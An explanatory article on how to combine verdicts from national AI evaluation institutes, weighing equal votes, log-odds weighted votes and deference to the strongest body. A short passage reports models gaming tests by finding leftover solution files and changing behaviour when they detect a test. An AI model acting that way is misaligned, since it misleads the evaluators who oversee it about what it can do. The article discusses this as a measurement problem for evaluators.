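# Weighting AI evaluation bodies by accuracy, or deferring to the strongest one

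## The evaluation bodies and the problem of unequal accuracy

An AI evaluation body is an organisation, usually a national institute, that tests advanced AI systems and reports whether they are dangerous. Its staff might check whether a model can break into a computer network or help somebody build a biological weapon. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies.

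The evaluation bodies differ widely in staff, money and access to models, and some are probably right more often than others. This becomes a practical problem when two of them examine the same model and disagree. A government could then count their reports equally, give more weight to the body it thinks more accurate, or follow that body alone. Theorists have studied such problems since the Marquis de Condorcet wrote on the accuracy of majority votes in 1785, and there is an exact answer under simple assumptions.

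### The bodies and their resources

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release. AISI reports annual funding of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. In October 2026 the British government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on developers' goodwill and that its early access lapsed for 17 days in 2026.

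Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Until 2026 the unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST gives the base figure as $11 million and requests another $16 million and 34 positions. NIST has 93 positions for AI work of every kind, so the centre's staff is probably smaller than AISI's technical staff alone.

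The gap in access is much narrower. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the work, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre's $10 million budget therefore understates the resources it can draw on. However, ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which limits what outsiders can learn from it.

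Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

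The Network works on evaluation methods. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first guide to good practice, covers how to run automated tests but not how to interpret the results. The other recent output listed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) is a set of essays by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, also on methods. Some members have tested models together, but there is no sign that the Network issues joint verdicts on whether a model is dangerous. Nobody, then, is combining these bodies' judgments by vote. The voting rules below are meant to help someone who has several reports, such as a minister or a company about to buy a model, reason about a conflict between them.

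### What resources can and cannot improve

The best evidence that resources matter comes from tests of different lengths. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI's researchers varied the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that a model could use on each task. In a set of narrow hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. A larger exercise, a simulated network called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

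The token limit can determine an evaluation body's verdict. A body that stopped every run of "The Last Ones" at 10 million tokens would conclude that no model can complete it, and would be wrong about each one that can. The limit also affected AISI's estimate of the length of hacking task at which the best current models succeed four times in five, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about fourteen hours with 50 million.

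Skilled staff matter too, because models do not always show their full abilities under default settings. Evaluators call the work of drawing those abilities out "elicitation", and testers who skip it may understate what a model can do. Elicitation is largely trial and error, in which testers reword instructions, adjust settings and read the output. NAAIMES recommends that they do this on one portion of the test questions, typically 70 to 80%, and take the reported score from questions they have not used. Without this separation, testers may fit their methods to the questions they report on and so overstate the model's abilities.

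Access before release also lets testers reach a verdict while it can still affect the release. Access to a version without safeguards lets them tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to.

The French institute, INESIA, addressed its essay to evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. As AISI summarises the advice, they should begin with light tests, which quickly show whether there is a signal worth pursuing in more depth. That is sensible, but a light test will miss an ability that appears only in very long runs, and the evaluators will then never run the deeper test.

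Still, a budget is not a measure of accuracy, partly because the benefit of longer runs depends on the subject. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual token budget, so a richer tester would have gained little by spending more. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code.

Other errors can affect both well-funded and poorly funded testers. NAAIMES warns of models that score well by cheating, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Automated graders may depart from human judgement, and a commercial provider may serve a degraded copy of the model without the testers noticing. Funding helps with some of these problems because it pays for people to read the records of each run, but it helps less with models that change their behaviour when they detect a test. A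 model can detect a test without mentioning it, and how to measure this is still an open research question.

Findings can also be changed between testing and publication. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials now answer informally to a White House office, and ABC News reported that some critics fear the centre's findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". If that happened, the centre's reports would become less accurate even though its tests were as good as before.

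### One question, one true answer, several verdicts

Comparing ways of combining reports requires a question with a yes-or-no answer, but test results are usually scores, or curves that rise with the token budget. Two bodies can seem to disagree when they have only measured different things. "It cannot do this with 2.5 million tokens" and "it can do this with 50 million" may both be true. A usable question specifies such details in advance, for example, "Can this model, with its safeguards off and a budget of 50 million tokens, complete 'The Last Ones' in at least half of its attempts?" That question has one true answer, even if nobody knows it. A body's verdict is the yes or no it gives.

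A body's competence, written p, is the probability that its verdict on a given kind of question is correct. A coin flip has a competence of 0.5. A body's competence can vary by subject, so one with excellent hackers may be mediocre at biology. The strongest body is the one with the highest competence on the question at hand, which may not be the best-funded one. Using a single number for each body means ignoring, for now, the difference between missing a real danger and reporting a false one.

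Verdicts are independent if, given the truth, knowing whether one body is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Independence in this statistical sense is separate from freedom from political pressure. Independent bodies will usually agree if both are usually right, but they have no tendency to fail on the same models. Two independent bodies with a competence of 0.8 are both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always made the same mistakes, they would both be wrong 20% of the time, and the second report would add nothing to the first. Independence is a strong assumption for AI testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's testing software, Inspect, and a flaw in a shared tool could mislead all its users at once.

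The prior is the probability one gives to an answer before hearing any verdict. An even prior treats yes and no as equally likely. Most people would put the prior probability of danger well below one half for a small, outdated model, but they might put it above one half for the successor to a model that had nearly crossed a danger threshold.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result about such verdicts is a case for counting heads. In the modern statement by Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, the theorem rests on five assumptions. There are exactly two possible answers, one of them correct. The prior is even. The voters are independent, they all have the same competence p, and the majority decides. With an odd number N of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

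P(N) = Σ C(N, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(N − h), summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N,

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the N voters are right. Each term is the probability that exactly h of them are right, and the sum takes in every case in which those h form a majority.

If three bodies each have a competence of 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.896, which is better than any of the three alone. With five such bodies, the majority's accuracy rises to 0.942, and with thirteen it passes 0.99. Whenever competence p is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

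When each body's competence is below one half, a majority vote is less accurate than a single body's judgment. Three bodies with a competence of 0.4 produce a correct majority only 35% of the time, and each further pair of such bodies lowers that figure. If a model needs 30 million tokens to show an ability, testers who all stop at 10 million will miss it every time, and adding more testers with the same limit won't help.

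Real evaluation bodies plainly violate the assumption of equal competence. Grofman and colleagues report a generalisation that drops this assumption. As long as average competence stays above one half, the majority's probability of being right still approaches one as the group grows without limit. This is little help to somebody with only three reports to read. Suppose that one body has a competence of 0.9 and two others have 0.6 each. A majority vote among them is right with probability 0.792. Three equal bodies with the same average competence, 0.7, would be right with probability 0.784, so the inequality has not harmed the majority. But relying on the strongest body alone is now better than taking a majority vote, because that body is right with probability 0.9.

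### Three rules

Somebody with several verdicts and some idea of each body's competence could follow any of three rules.

- Equal votes: every body counts for one, and the majority verdict stands.
- Weighted votes: each body's vote has a weight that depends on its competence, and the side with the greater total weight wins. For independent judges the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right.
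- Deference: the strongest body's verdict stands, whatever the others report. The theoretical literature calls this the expert rule.

The rules give different results when the strongest body reports a danger and two weaker ones report none. Equal voting then gives "no danger", while deference gives "danger". The result of a weighted vote depends on how much stronger the strongest body is than the other two.

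Equal voting and deference are both special cases of weighted voting. Giving every body the same weight produces a simple majority, and giving one body more weight than all the others together produces deference. The best weighted vote is therefore at least as accurate as either, provided that the weights are based on the bodies' true competences. Budgets, staff numbers and access agreements do not measure competence. AISI's £66 million and CAISSI's 40 evaluations may be reasons to expect a high p, but they are not estimates of it.

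## How much weight each judge should get

Written with the natural logarithm, ln, the best weight for an independent body of competence p is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A body with a competence of 0.8 is right four times for every time it is wrong, so its odds are 4 and its log-odds weight is ln 4, or 1.39. Nitzan and Paroush (1982, *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*) and Shapley and Grofman (1984, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*) arrived at this weighting rule independently. The 1982 paper is about people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as three department heads who run a firm together.

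### The assumptions

The theorem says that no other rule gives a higher probability of a correct decision, provided that three of Condorcet's assumptions hold (two possible answers, an even prior and independent verdicts) and that:

- missing a real danger and reporting a false one are equally costly;
- the person combining the verdicts knows each body's competence;
- each body is equally likely to be right whichever answer is true;
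- every body gives a verdict.

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) states the last two conditions explicitly and shows that an uneven prior or unequal costs would only add a constant to one side of the sum. Linked errors and unknown competences cause more trouble.

No rule for combining the bodies' verdicts is more accurate than the weighted vote. A rule assigns an answer to every possible pattern of verdicts, and n bodies can produce 2^n patterns, so there are 2^(2^n) rules, as Berend and Sapir note. With five bodies, that is about 4.3 billion. Most of them are absurd, but they include every possible system of vetoes, special majorities and subcommittees.

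The weights for a range of competences are:

| Competence p | Odds of being right | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

The weight rises slowly in the middle of the range and steeply near certainty. A body that improves from 0.60 to 0.69 gains 0.39 in weight, while one that improves from 0.90 to 0.99 gains 2.40, because it has cut its errors from one in ten to one in a hundred. Mistakes about competence are therefore most serious at the top of the range. Rating a body at 0.99 when its true competence is 0.95 gives it more than one and a half times the weight it should have.

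### Deriving the weights

Suppose body A, with a competence of 0.8, reports a danger, while bodies B and C, with 0.7 each, report none. Because the bodies judge independently, we can multiply the probabilities. If the danger is real, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072. If there is no danger, A is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098. The three verdicts are therefore somewhat more likely if there is no danger.

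The general case works in the same way. Let D be the set of bodies that report a danger and N the set that report none. Writing ∏ for a product, the probability of the observed verdicts under each answer is

P(verdicts | danger) = ∏ over D of p_i × ∏ over N of (1 − p_i)

P(verdicts | no danger) = ∏ over D of (1 − p_i) × ∏ over N of p_i

Dividing the first line by the second gives a ratio R, in which each body contributes only its own odds:

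R = [∏ over D of p_i/(1 − p_i)] ÷ [∏ over N of p_i/(1 − p_i)]

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and the division into a subtraction:

ln R = (sum of w_i over D) − (sum of w_i over N)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after hearing the verdicts are the prior odds multiplied by R. An even prior means prior odds of 1, so the odds after the verdicts equal R. When the bodies in D have the greater total weight, ln R is positive and danger is the more probable answer. Since both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to choose the more probable answer, which is what the weighted vote does.

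The sum also measures confidence. The probability of danger is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is ln R. In the example, L is 1.39 − 0.85 − 0.85, or −0.31, which gives a 42% probability of danger. The weighted vote is "no danger", but a minister who saw only that result would not know how close it was.

### The pairing proof

Berend and Kontorovich (2015) give a shorter proof in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*. They describe each outcome by which bodies are right and which are wrong, and pair it with the opposite outcome, in which each body that was right is wrong and vice versa.

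Somebody who sees A on one side and B and C on the other knows that one of two mirror-image outcomes has occurred, but not which. Any rule that picks a side is right in one of them and wrong in the other. The most it can do is pick the side that is more probably right, and favouring "danger" or "no danger" as such does not help when the prior is even. For the same three bodies, there are four pairs:

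| Split | First side right | Second side right |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C against nobody | 0.392 | 0.018 |
| A against B and C | 0.072 | 0.098 |
| A and B against C | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| A and C against B | 0.168 | 0.042 |

Adding the larger number from each of the four rows gives 0.826, and no rule can be right more often than that. Body A alone would be right with probability 0.8.

The last step is to show that the weighted vote picks the larger number in every row. Within each pair, the probability of one outcome divided by that of its mirror image equals e^S, where S is the total weight of the first side minus the total weight of the second. The heavier side is therefore always more likely to be right.

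### Two strong bodies and three weak ones

Shapley and Grofman's main example is a group of five with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If one of the two strongest members decides alone, the decision is right with probability 0.900. A simple majority does worse, at 0.877. A weighted vote reaches 0.927, although it adds only one equally strong member and three who do little better than a coin flip.

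The log-odds weights are 2.20 for each strong member and 0.41 for each weak one. When the two strong members agree, they decide the result, because their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the 1.22 of the other three. When they disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the weak members decides.

The two strong members are both right 81% of the time and split 18% of the time. When they split, following either one is right half the time, while the majority of the three weak members is right 64.8% of the time. Using that majority to break ties gives the group an overall accuracy of 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927. Without the tie-breakers, adding a second strong member would not have improved accuracy, because two equally good judges who can tie are no more accurate together than either is alone.

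When the two strong members disagree, the majority of the three weak members decides the result under both simple majority and weighted voting. The two rules give different results only when the strong members agree and all three weak members oppose them. This happens about 5% of the time, and simple majority is less accurate overall because the strong pair is right in 96% of those cases.

The weights in the 1984 paper are different because Shapley and Grofman used logarithms to base 10, though they write that they used base e. For a competence of 0.9, they give 0.9542, whereas the natural logarithm gives 2.197. The error doesn't change which side has more weight, because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same constant.

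A body of competence 0.9 gets about 5.4 times the weight of a body of competence 0.6, so six of the weaker bodies should outweigh the stronger one if they all disagree with it. This does not make six weaker bodies as accurate as the stronger one, because they seldom all agree. It takes about forty of them, voting by majority, to be right as often as the stronger body alone.

Berend and Kontorovich take this into account by adding up (p − ½) × w over the members of a panel, a total they call its committee potential, Φ. A body with accuracy 0.9 contributes 0.88 to it and a body with accuracy 0.6 only 0.04. The weighted vote errs with probability at most e^(−Φ/2). For Shapley and Grofman's five members this bound is 0.39, while the true error probability is 0.073, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for a panel as small as the ones a government is likely to have. Φ is more useful in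 theory, because a weighted vote becomes reliable if and only if Φ becomes large.

### What the weights do and do not depend on

A body's weight depends only on its own competence, not on how many other bodies there are or how competent they are. Shapley and Grofman found this counterintuitive, since one might expect an average judge to deserve more weight among poor judges than among experts. Grofman and colleagues connect it to the fact that, under Bayes' theorem, the final probability does not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Each verdict adds the same amount to the sum, whatever the other verdicts have already added.

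This would be convenient for anyone who keeps a list of weights for the AI institutes. If one institute did not test a particular model, its weight would be left out of the sum, and a new institute could join without changing the others' weights. Shapley and Grofman add that, apart from a change of scale, no other formula gives each judge a fixed weight that produces the best decision in every group.

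Within a single group, however, many sets of weights lead to the same decisions. For the group of five, Shapley and Grofman list several that do as well as the log-odds weights, among them (0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16), (0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and even (0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15), which gives the two equally competent strong members quite different weights. Two votes for each strong member and one for each weak member would also work. All these weights are equivalent because they let the same combinations of members outvote the rest.

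There are few such sets of winning combinations to choose from. In *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts*, Karotkin, Nitzan and Paroush consider only seven weighted majority rules, because no others can be optimal for panels of up to five (leaving aside which expert takes which place in the rule). Rough knowledge of competence may therefore be enough to choose the best rule. For example, whether the two strong members had competences of 0.65 each or 0.99 each, the best rule would still be to follow them when they agree and let the others decide when they don't.

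A body with a competence below 0.5 gets a negative weight. At 0.4 the weight is −0.41, so that body's report of a danger counts the same as a report of "no danger" from a body with a competence of 0.6. At 0.5 the weight is zero and the verdict makes no difference.

A poor record alone, though, does not justify reversing a real institute's verdicts. The body that stops every run of "The Last Ones" too early would answer "no" whatever the truth was, so its verdict contains no information and deserves a weight of zero. But if most of the models it tests can complete the exercise, its competence is below 0.5, and the formula would turn each "no" into a "yes". The formula fails here because the body's chance of being right depends on which answer is true.

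### Weight and power

A body's weight depends only on that body, but its power to change the outcome also depends on the other bodies' weights.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of three people with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third person outweighs the other two together and so decides alone. The second can never affect the result, and game theorists call such a voter a dummy. If the first person's competence improves to 0.65, that person's weight rises to 0.62. Any two of the three can then outvote the other, so the best rule becomes a simple majority. The second person now has as much power as the others, although their own competence and weight haven't changed.

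Power can also fall in this way. One common measure, the Banzhaf index, is based on the number of ways the others can vote that leave the outcome up to a given voter. In the group of five, the other four members can vote in 16 ways, and each strong member is decisive in eight of them and each weak member in four. If one strong member's competence improves from 0.90 to 0.94, that member's verdict stands unless all four others oppose it. The other strong member still has a competence of 0.90 and a weight of 2.20, but is now decisive in only two of the 16 cases, the same as each member with a competence of 0.60.

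An institute could keep up its standards and still have its reports hardly ever change a decision, because a better-equipped institute had become more accurate. Its power to change decisions would therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Where the result came from

Grofman's five-member example came before the theorem and, according to Grofman and colleagues, prompted the game theorist Lloyd Shapley to work out a proof in 1979, which he didn't publish. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, circulated their own proof as a discussion paper in 1980 and published it in 1982. Shapley and Grofman published their article in 1984 but left out Shapley's proof because it was similar to those already in print.

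By then, Thomas Cover, a statistician at Stanford, had helped them find earlier versions of the mathematics in engineering work unrelated to voting. One was William Pierce's 1961 thesis on using redundancy to make digital systems more reliable. Another was in *Linear Separation and Learning* (1968), by Minsky and Papert, who wanted a machine to classify an object from the results of several yes-or-no tests. Minsky and Papert multiplied the probabilities, took logarithms and reached the same weights. They compared the procedure to a balance scale, on which the prior is the starting weight and each test adds its weight of evidence to one pan or the other.

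Berend and Kontorovich trace the idea back further, to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's 1933 work on statistical tests. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best way to choose between two hypotheses is to compare the probability of the data under each. The ratio of those two probabilities is R in the derivation above.

In machine learning, the rule is called naive Bayes. A naive Bayes classifier sorts items into classes, such as spam and ordinary email, by multiplying the probabilities of their features as though the features were independent within each class. Here the features are the bodies' verdicts. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2012), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, set out when each rule is optimal. Simple majority is optimal when all the judges are equally accurate. The log-odds vote is optimal when accuracy differs between judges but each judge is equally accurate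 whichever answer is true. Full naive Bayes also allows a judge's accuracy to depend on which answer is true, but it has more parameters to estimate. By their count, five judges and two possible answers require 7 parameters for the weighted vote and 22 for naive Bayes.

Kuncheva and Rodríguez also compared the rules on 73 real data sets. The judges were 100 decision trees, simple programs that classify an item using a series of tests. No rule was clearly the best, although naive Bayes had a slight edge. This is weak evidence against weighting the AI institutes, because the trees learned from overlapping samples of the same data, so they probably had similar accuracies and shared many errors. The group was also large, and Shapley and Grofman had expected simple majority to be nearly optimal in large groups, whereas in their group of five, the right weights cut the error rate from 12.3% to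 7.3%.

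## When the strongest judge should decide alone

Deferring to the strongest body is as accurate as weighted voting when that body has so much weight that all the others together cannot outvote it.

### The condition for deference

Call the strongest body number 1, and suppose that every body has a competence of at least 0.5. The hardest case for deference is the one in which bodies 2 to n all contradict body 1. The weighted vote still sides with body 1 if

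w_1 ≥ w_2 + w_3 + … + w_n

If this inequality holds, body 1 also outweighs its opponents when some of the other bodies agree with it, because each body that agrees adds its weight to body 1's side and removes it from the other. The weighted vote therefore always gives the same verdict as body 1 alone. Since no rule is more accurate than the weighted vote, none is more accurate than deferring to body 1.

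If the inequality fails, the other bodies are more likely to be right than body 1 when they all disagree with it. A rule that followed body 1 except in that case would be right more often than always deferring to it. Deference is therefore optimal exactly when the inequality holds.

In terms of odds rather than log-odds, the condition is

p_1/(1 − p_1) ≥ [p_2/(1 − p_2)] × [p_3/(1 − p_3)] × … × [p_n/(1 − p_n)]

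The strongest body should decide alone if its odds of being right are at least the product of the others' odds. In Shapley and Grofman's example, three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time have odds of 1.22, 1.50 and 2.33. The first two odds multiply to 1.83, which is less than 2.33, so the third person should decide alone. That person is right 70% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a simple majority of the three.

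With the first person at 0.65, the product is 1.86 × 1.50 = 2.79, and a simple majority is now right 71.9% of the time, so it does better than deferring to the strongest judge. The best rule changes when the first person's competence reaches 0.609, where both rules are right 70% of the time. A small mistake about that person's competence near this point would therefore do little harm.

### Why a second opinion changes nothing

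With only two bodies, the condition always holds. If the weaker body agrees with the stronger one, it doesn't change the decision. If it disagrees, the stronger one outweighs it. A government with one British and one American report can therefore do no better than follow the institute it thinks is more accurate on the question, as long as the prior is even and both kinds of error are equally bad.

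The weaker body's report still affects how confident the government should be. Suppose the competences are 0.9 and 0.7. When the two bodies agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 2.33 = 21, or a probability of 95.5%. When they disagree, the odds that the stronger one is right are 9 ÷ 2.33 = 3.86, or 79.4%. A minister who can only answer yes or no would act the same way in both cases, but one who can also order further tests might do so only after a disagreement.

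### A strongest body with a competence of 0.9

The strongest body in the following table has a competence of 0.9, which gives it odds of 9. Each row adds a different set of weaker bodies.

| Other bodies | Product of their odds | Opponents needed to outvote the strongest | Accuracy of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.7 | 2.33 | Impossible | 0.900 |
| Two at 0.7 | 5.44 | Impossible | 0.900 |
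| Three at 0.7 | 12.7 | All 3 | 0.910 |
| Five at 0.7 | 69.2 | 4 of 5 | 0.925 |
| Nine at 0.7 | 2,050 | 6 of 9 | 0.950 |
| Five at 0.6 | 7.59 | Impossible | 0.900 |
| Nine at 0.6 | 38.4 | 8 of 9 | 0.904 |

Suppose three bodies independently judge a yes-or-no question, one with accuracy 0.9 and two with accuracy 0.7. The odds that the strongest body is right are 0.9/0.1, or 9. The combined odds for the other two when they agree are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.44. Because 5.44 is less than 9, the two weaker bodies can never outvote the strongest one when votes are weighted by accuracy. Giving all three equal votes would lower the accuracy from 0.9 to 0.868.

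Three bodies with accuracy 0.7 can outvote the strongest body, with accuracy 0.9, if they are unanimous. Siding with them corrects an error when the strongest body is wrong and all three are right, which happens in 0.1 × 0.7³ = 3.43% of cases. It introduces an error when the strongest body is right and all three are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.3³ = 2.43% of cases. Accuracy therefore rises by one percentage point, from 0.900 to 0.910.

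With nine bodies at 0.7, some will usually agree with the strongest body, and each of those cancels one opponent. The strongest body's weight is 2.20 and each of the others has 0.85, so the opponents need a lead of three, or a split of at least six to three. The weighted vote is right in two kinds of case:

- The strongest body is right and at most five of the nine are wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.877.
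- The strongest body is wrong and at least six of the nine are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.730 = 0.073.

Together these make 0.950. A majority vote among the nine alone would be right with probability 0.901, so they are about as good as the strongest body. A single second judge of that quality would add nothing, but the size of the nine's majority also shows how strong their evidence is. An eight-to-one majority outweighs the strongest body's verdict, but a five-to-four majority does not.

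Nine bodies with an accuracy of 0.6 have a weight of 0.41 each, so they need a lead of at least six votes to overrule a judge with an accuracy of 0.9. Nine votes can't split with a lead of exactly six, so they need at least eight to one. At least eight bodies are right 7.05% of the time, and at least eight are wrong 0.38% of the time. The net gain is 0.1 × 0.0705 − 0.9 × 0.0038, or about 0.0036, which raises the accuracy to 0.904.

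Adding a few good bodies can raise accuracy more than adding many mediocre ones. Two bodies with a competence of 0.8 can together outvote the strongest body, and adding them raises accuracy to 0.928, slightly more than adding five at 0.7 does. For two equally competent bodies, the threshold for outvoting the strongest is a competence of 0.75, where their odds are 3 each and multiply to 9, which equals the strongest body's odds.

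### How often deference is the best rule

Nobody has measured the AI institutes' competences, so nobody can say whether they meet the condition. Theorists have studied a more abstract version of the problem, in which they treat each judge's competence as a random number and calculate how often the strongest judge outweighs all the others. Their results might help somebody who knows how the judges rank but not how accurate each one is.

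The simplest assumption is a uniform distribution, in which every competence between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely. Nitzan and Paroush simulated small panels under this assumption, and *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reproduces the results. Deferring to the strongest judge was the best rule for 67.5% of panels of three, 37.3% of panels of four and 19.9% of panels of five.

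*The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (Sapir, 1998) instead assumes that the log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, which makes large weights rarer than small ones. The probability that deferring to the strongest of n judges is optimal is then exactly n/2^(n−1).

To prove this, we compare one judge's weight with the first rival's. Both weights come from the same distribution, so the judge's is larger with probability one half. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so if the judge's weight is larger, the excess has the same distribution as a new weight. That excess is therefore larger than the second rival's weight with probability one half. Repeating this for all n − 1 rivals gives a probability of (1/2)^(n − 1) that the judge outweighs them combined. Any of the n judges could be the one who outweighs the rest, which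 gives the factor n.

| Judges | Deference, uniform competences | Simple majority, uniform competences | Deference, exponential weights | Simple majority, exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 2.2% | 31% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.9% | below 0.02% | 3.5% | 0.0002% |

*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (Berend and Harmse, 1993) derives the formulas behind the uniform figures for nine judges. If all ten members of the AI institutes' network reported on the same model, the chance that deferring to the strongest member was the best rule would be about 0.4% with uniform competences and 2% with exponential weights. With three reports, the chance would be above 50% under either assumption.

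These figures depend heavily on the judges' average competence. Berend and Sapir (2002), in *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II*, varied it with a parameter that moves the whole distribution of competence from near chance to near certainty. The table below shows average competence in place of that parameter.

| Average competence | Deference best, three judges | Deference best, five judges | Simple majority best, five judges |
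|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 94% | 74% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 85% | 48% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.83 | 48% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.88 | 36% | 2% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 14% | 0% | 40% |

One good judge easily outweighs the rest when most of them are barely better than a coin flip, but even the weakest judge has substantial weight when all are accurate. In large panels, deference is far more likely than simple majority to be the best rule at any average competence in this family of distributions. But with five judges, simple majority becomes more likely to be best once average competence exceeds about 0.82.

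The probability that deferring to the strongest judge is optimal depends on how accuracy is distributed among judges, and no general law covers every distribution. Berend and Sapir (2006) construct a distribution for which this probability approaches 100% as the panel grows, and show that for others it can fall towards zero arbitrarily fast.

### Being the best rule and being a good rule

Deferring to the strongest judge can be accurate even when it is unlikely to be optimal, as Berend and Sapir caution in several papers. Deference is suboptimal if it gives the wrong advice in a single situation, when everybody else opposes the strongest judge, and that situation may be very rare.

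With uniform competences, the best of nine judges is right 95% of the time on average. Deferring to that judge therefore does about as well as a simple majority of the nine, although deference is the best possible rule for fewer than one panel in a hundred. In smaller panels, deference is right more often than a simple majority, at 87.5% against 84.4% for three judges and 91.7% against 89.6% for five. But deference requires a correct ranking of the judges, and following one picked at random would be right only 75% of the time.

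Gradstein and Nitzan (1986), in *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules*, compared rules by their expected accuracy as well as by their chance of being optimal. They also studied a compromise called the balanced expert rule, under which the strongest judge decides unless a certain number of the next best all disagree. With five judges, overruling the strongest might take the next three or all four of the others.

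This compromise is often the right one. Berend and Sapir's *Between the expert and majority rules* gives the probability that each of the seven possible weighted rules is optimal for a panel of five. When competences are uniformly distributed, in 22.9% of panels the best rule lets the other judges overrule the strongest only if the next three all agree, and in 10.7% only if all four others do. Pure deference is best in another 19.9%. So in 53.5% of such panels, the strongest judge should prevail against any two opponents. With exponentially distributed weights, the figure is 62%.

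### Adding weaker bodies to a simple majority

Adding an independent body can make a simple majority vote less accurate, but not a correctly weighted one, because a body with little to contribute gets little weight. Feld and Grofman (1984) studied this problem with simple majorities in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, because voters' competence is often unknown and weighting is often impractical.

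They proved that, if every member has a competence of at least 0.5, adding a member who is more accurate than the group's majority vote is certain to help. Being better than the average member is not enough. In their counterexample, a group has competences of 0.5, 1 and 1, so its majority is always right. Adding a member with a competence of 0.9, above the group's average of 0.83, lowers the group's accuracy to 0.975, because four members can tie and must then toss a coin.

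A newcomer who is less competent than the group's average, however, will get better decisions from the enlarged group than they would make alone, again provided that nobody is worse than a coin flip.

Weaker members can help in pairs even when adding just one would do harm, because a panel with an even number of members can tie. Three bodies with an accuracy of 0.7 each have a majority accuracy of 0.784. Adding one body at 0.6 lowers this to about 0.753 if a coin toss settles ties, but adding another at 0.65 as well raises it to 0.796. The individual accuracies in this example come from Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *Are Two Better than One?*, which proves that two new members improve the simple majority of a panel with an odd number of members if their log-odds weights add up to more than the weight of any existing member.

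The two newcomers can change the outcome only when the existing panel splits by one vote and both join the minority. They should then prevail, because their combined odds, 1.50 × 1.86 = 2.79, exceed the 2.33 of the one extra member on the other side. The comparison is the same as in Shapley and Grofman's three-person group, no matter how many members at 0.7 the panel already has.

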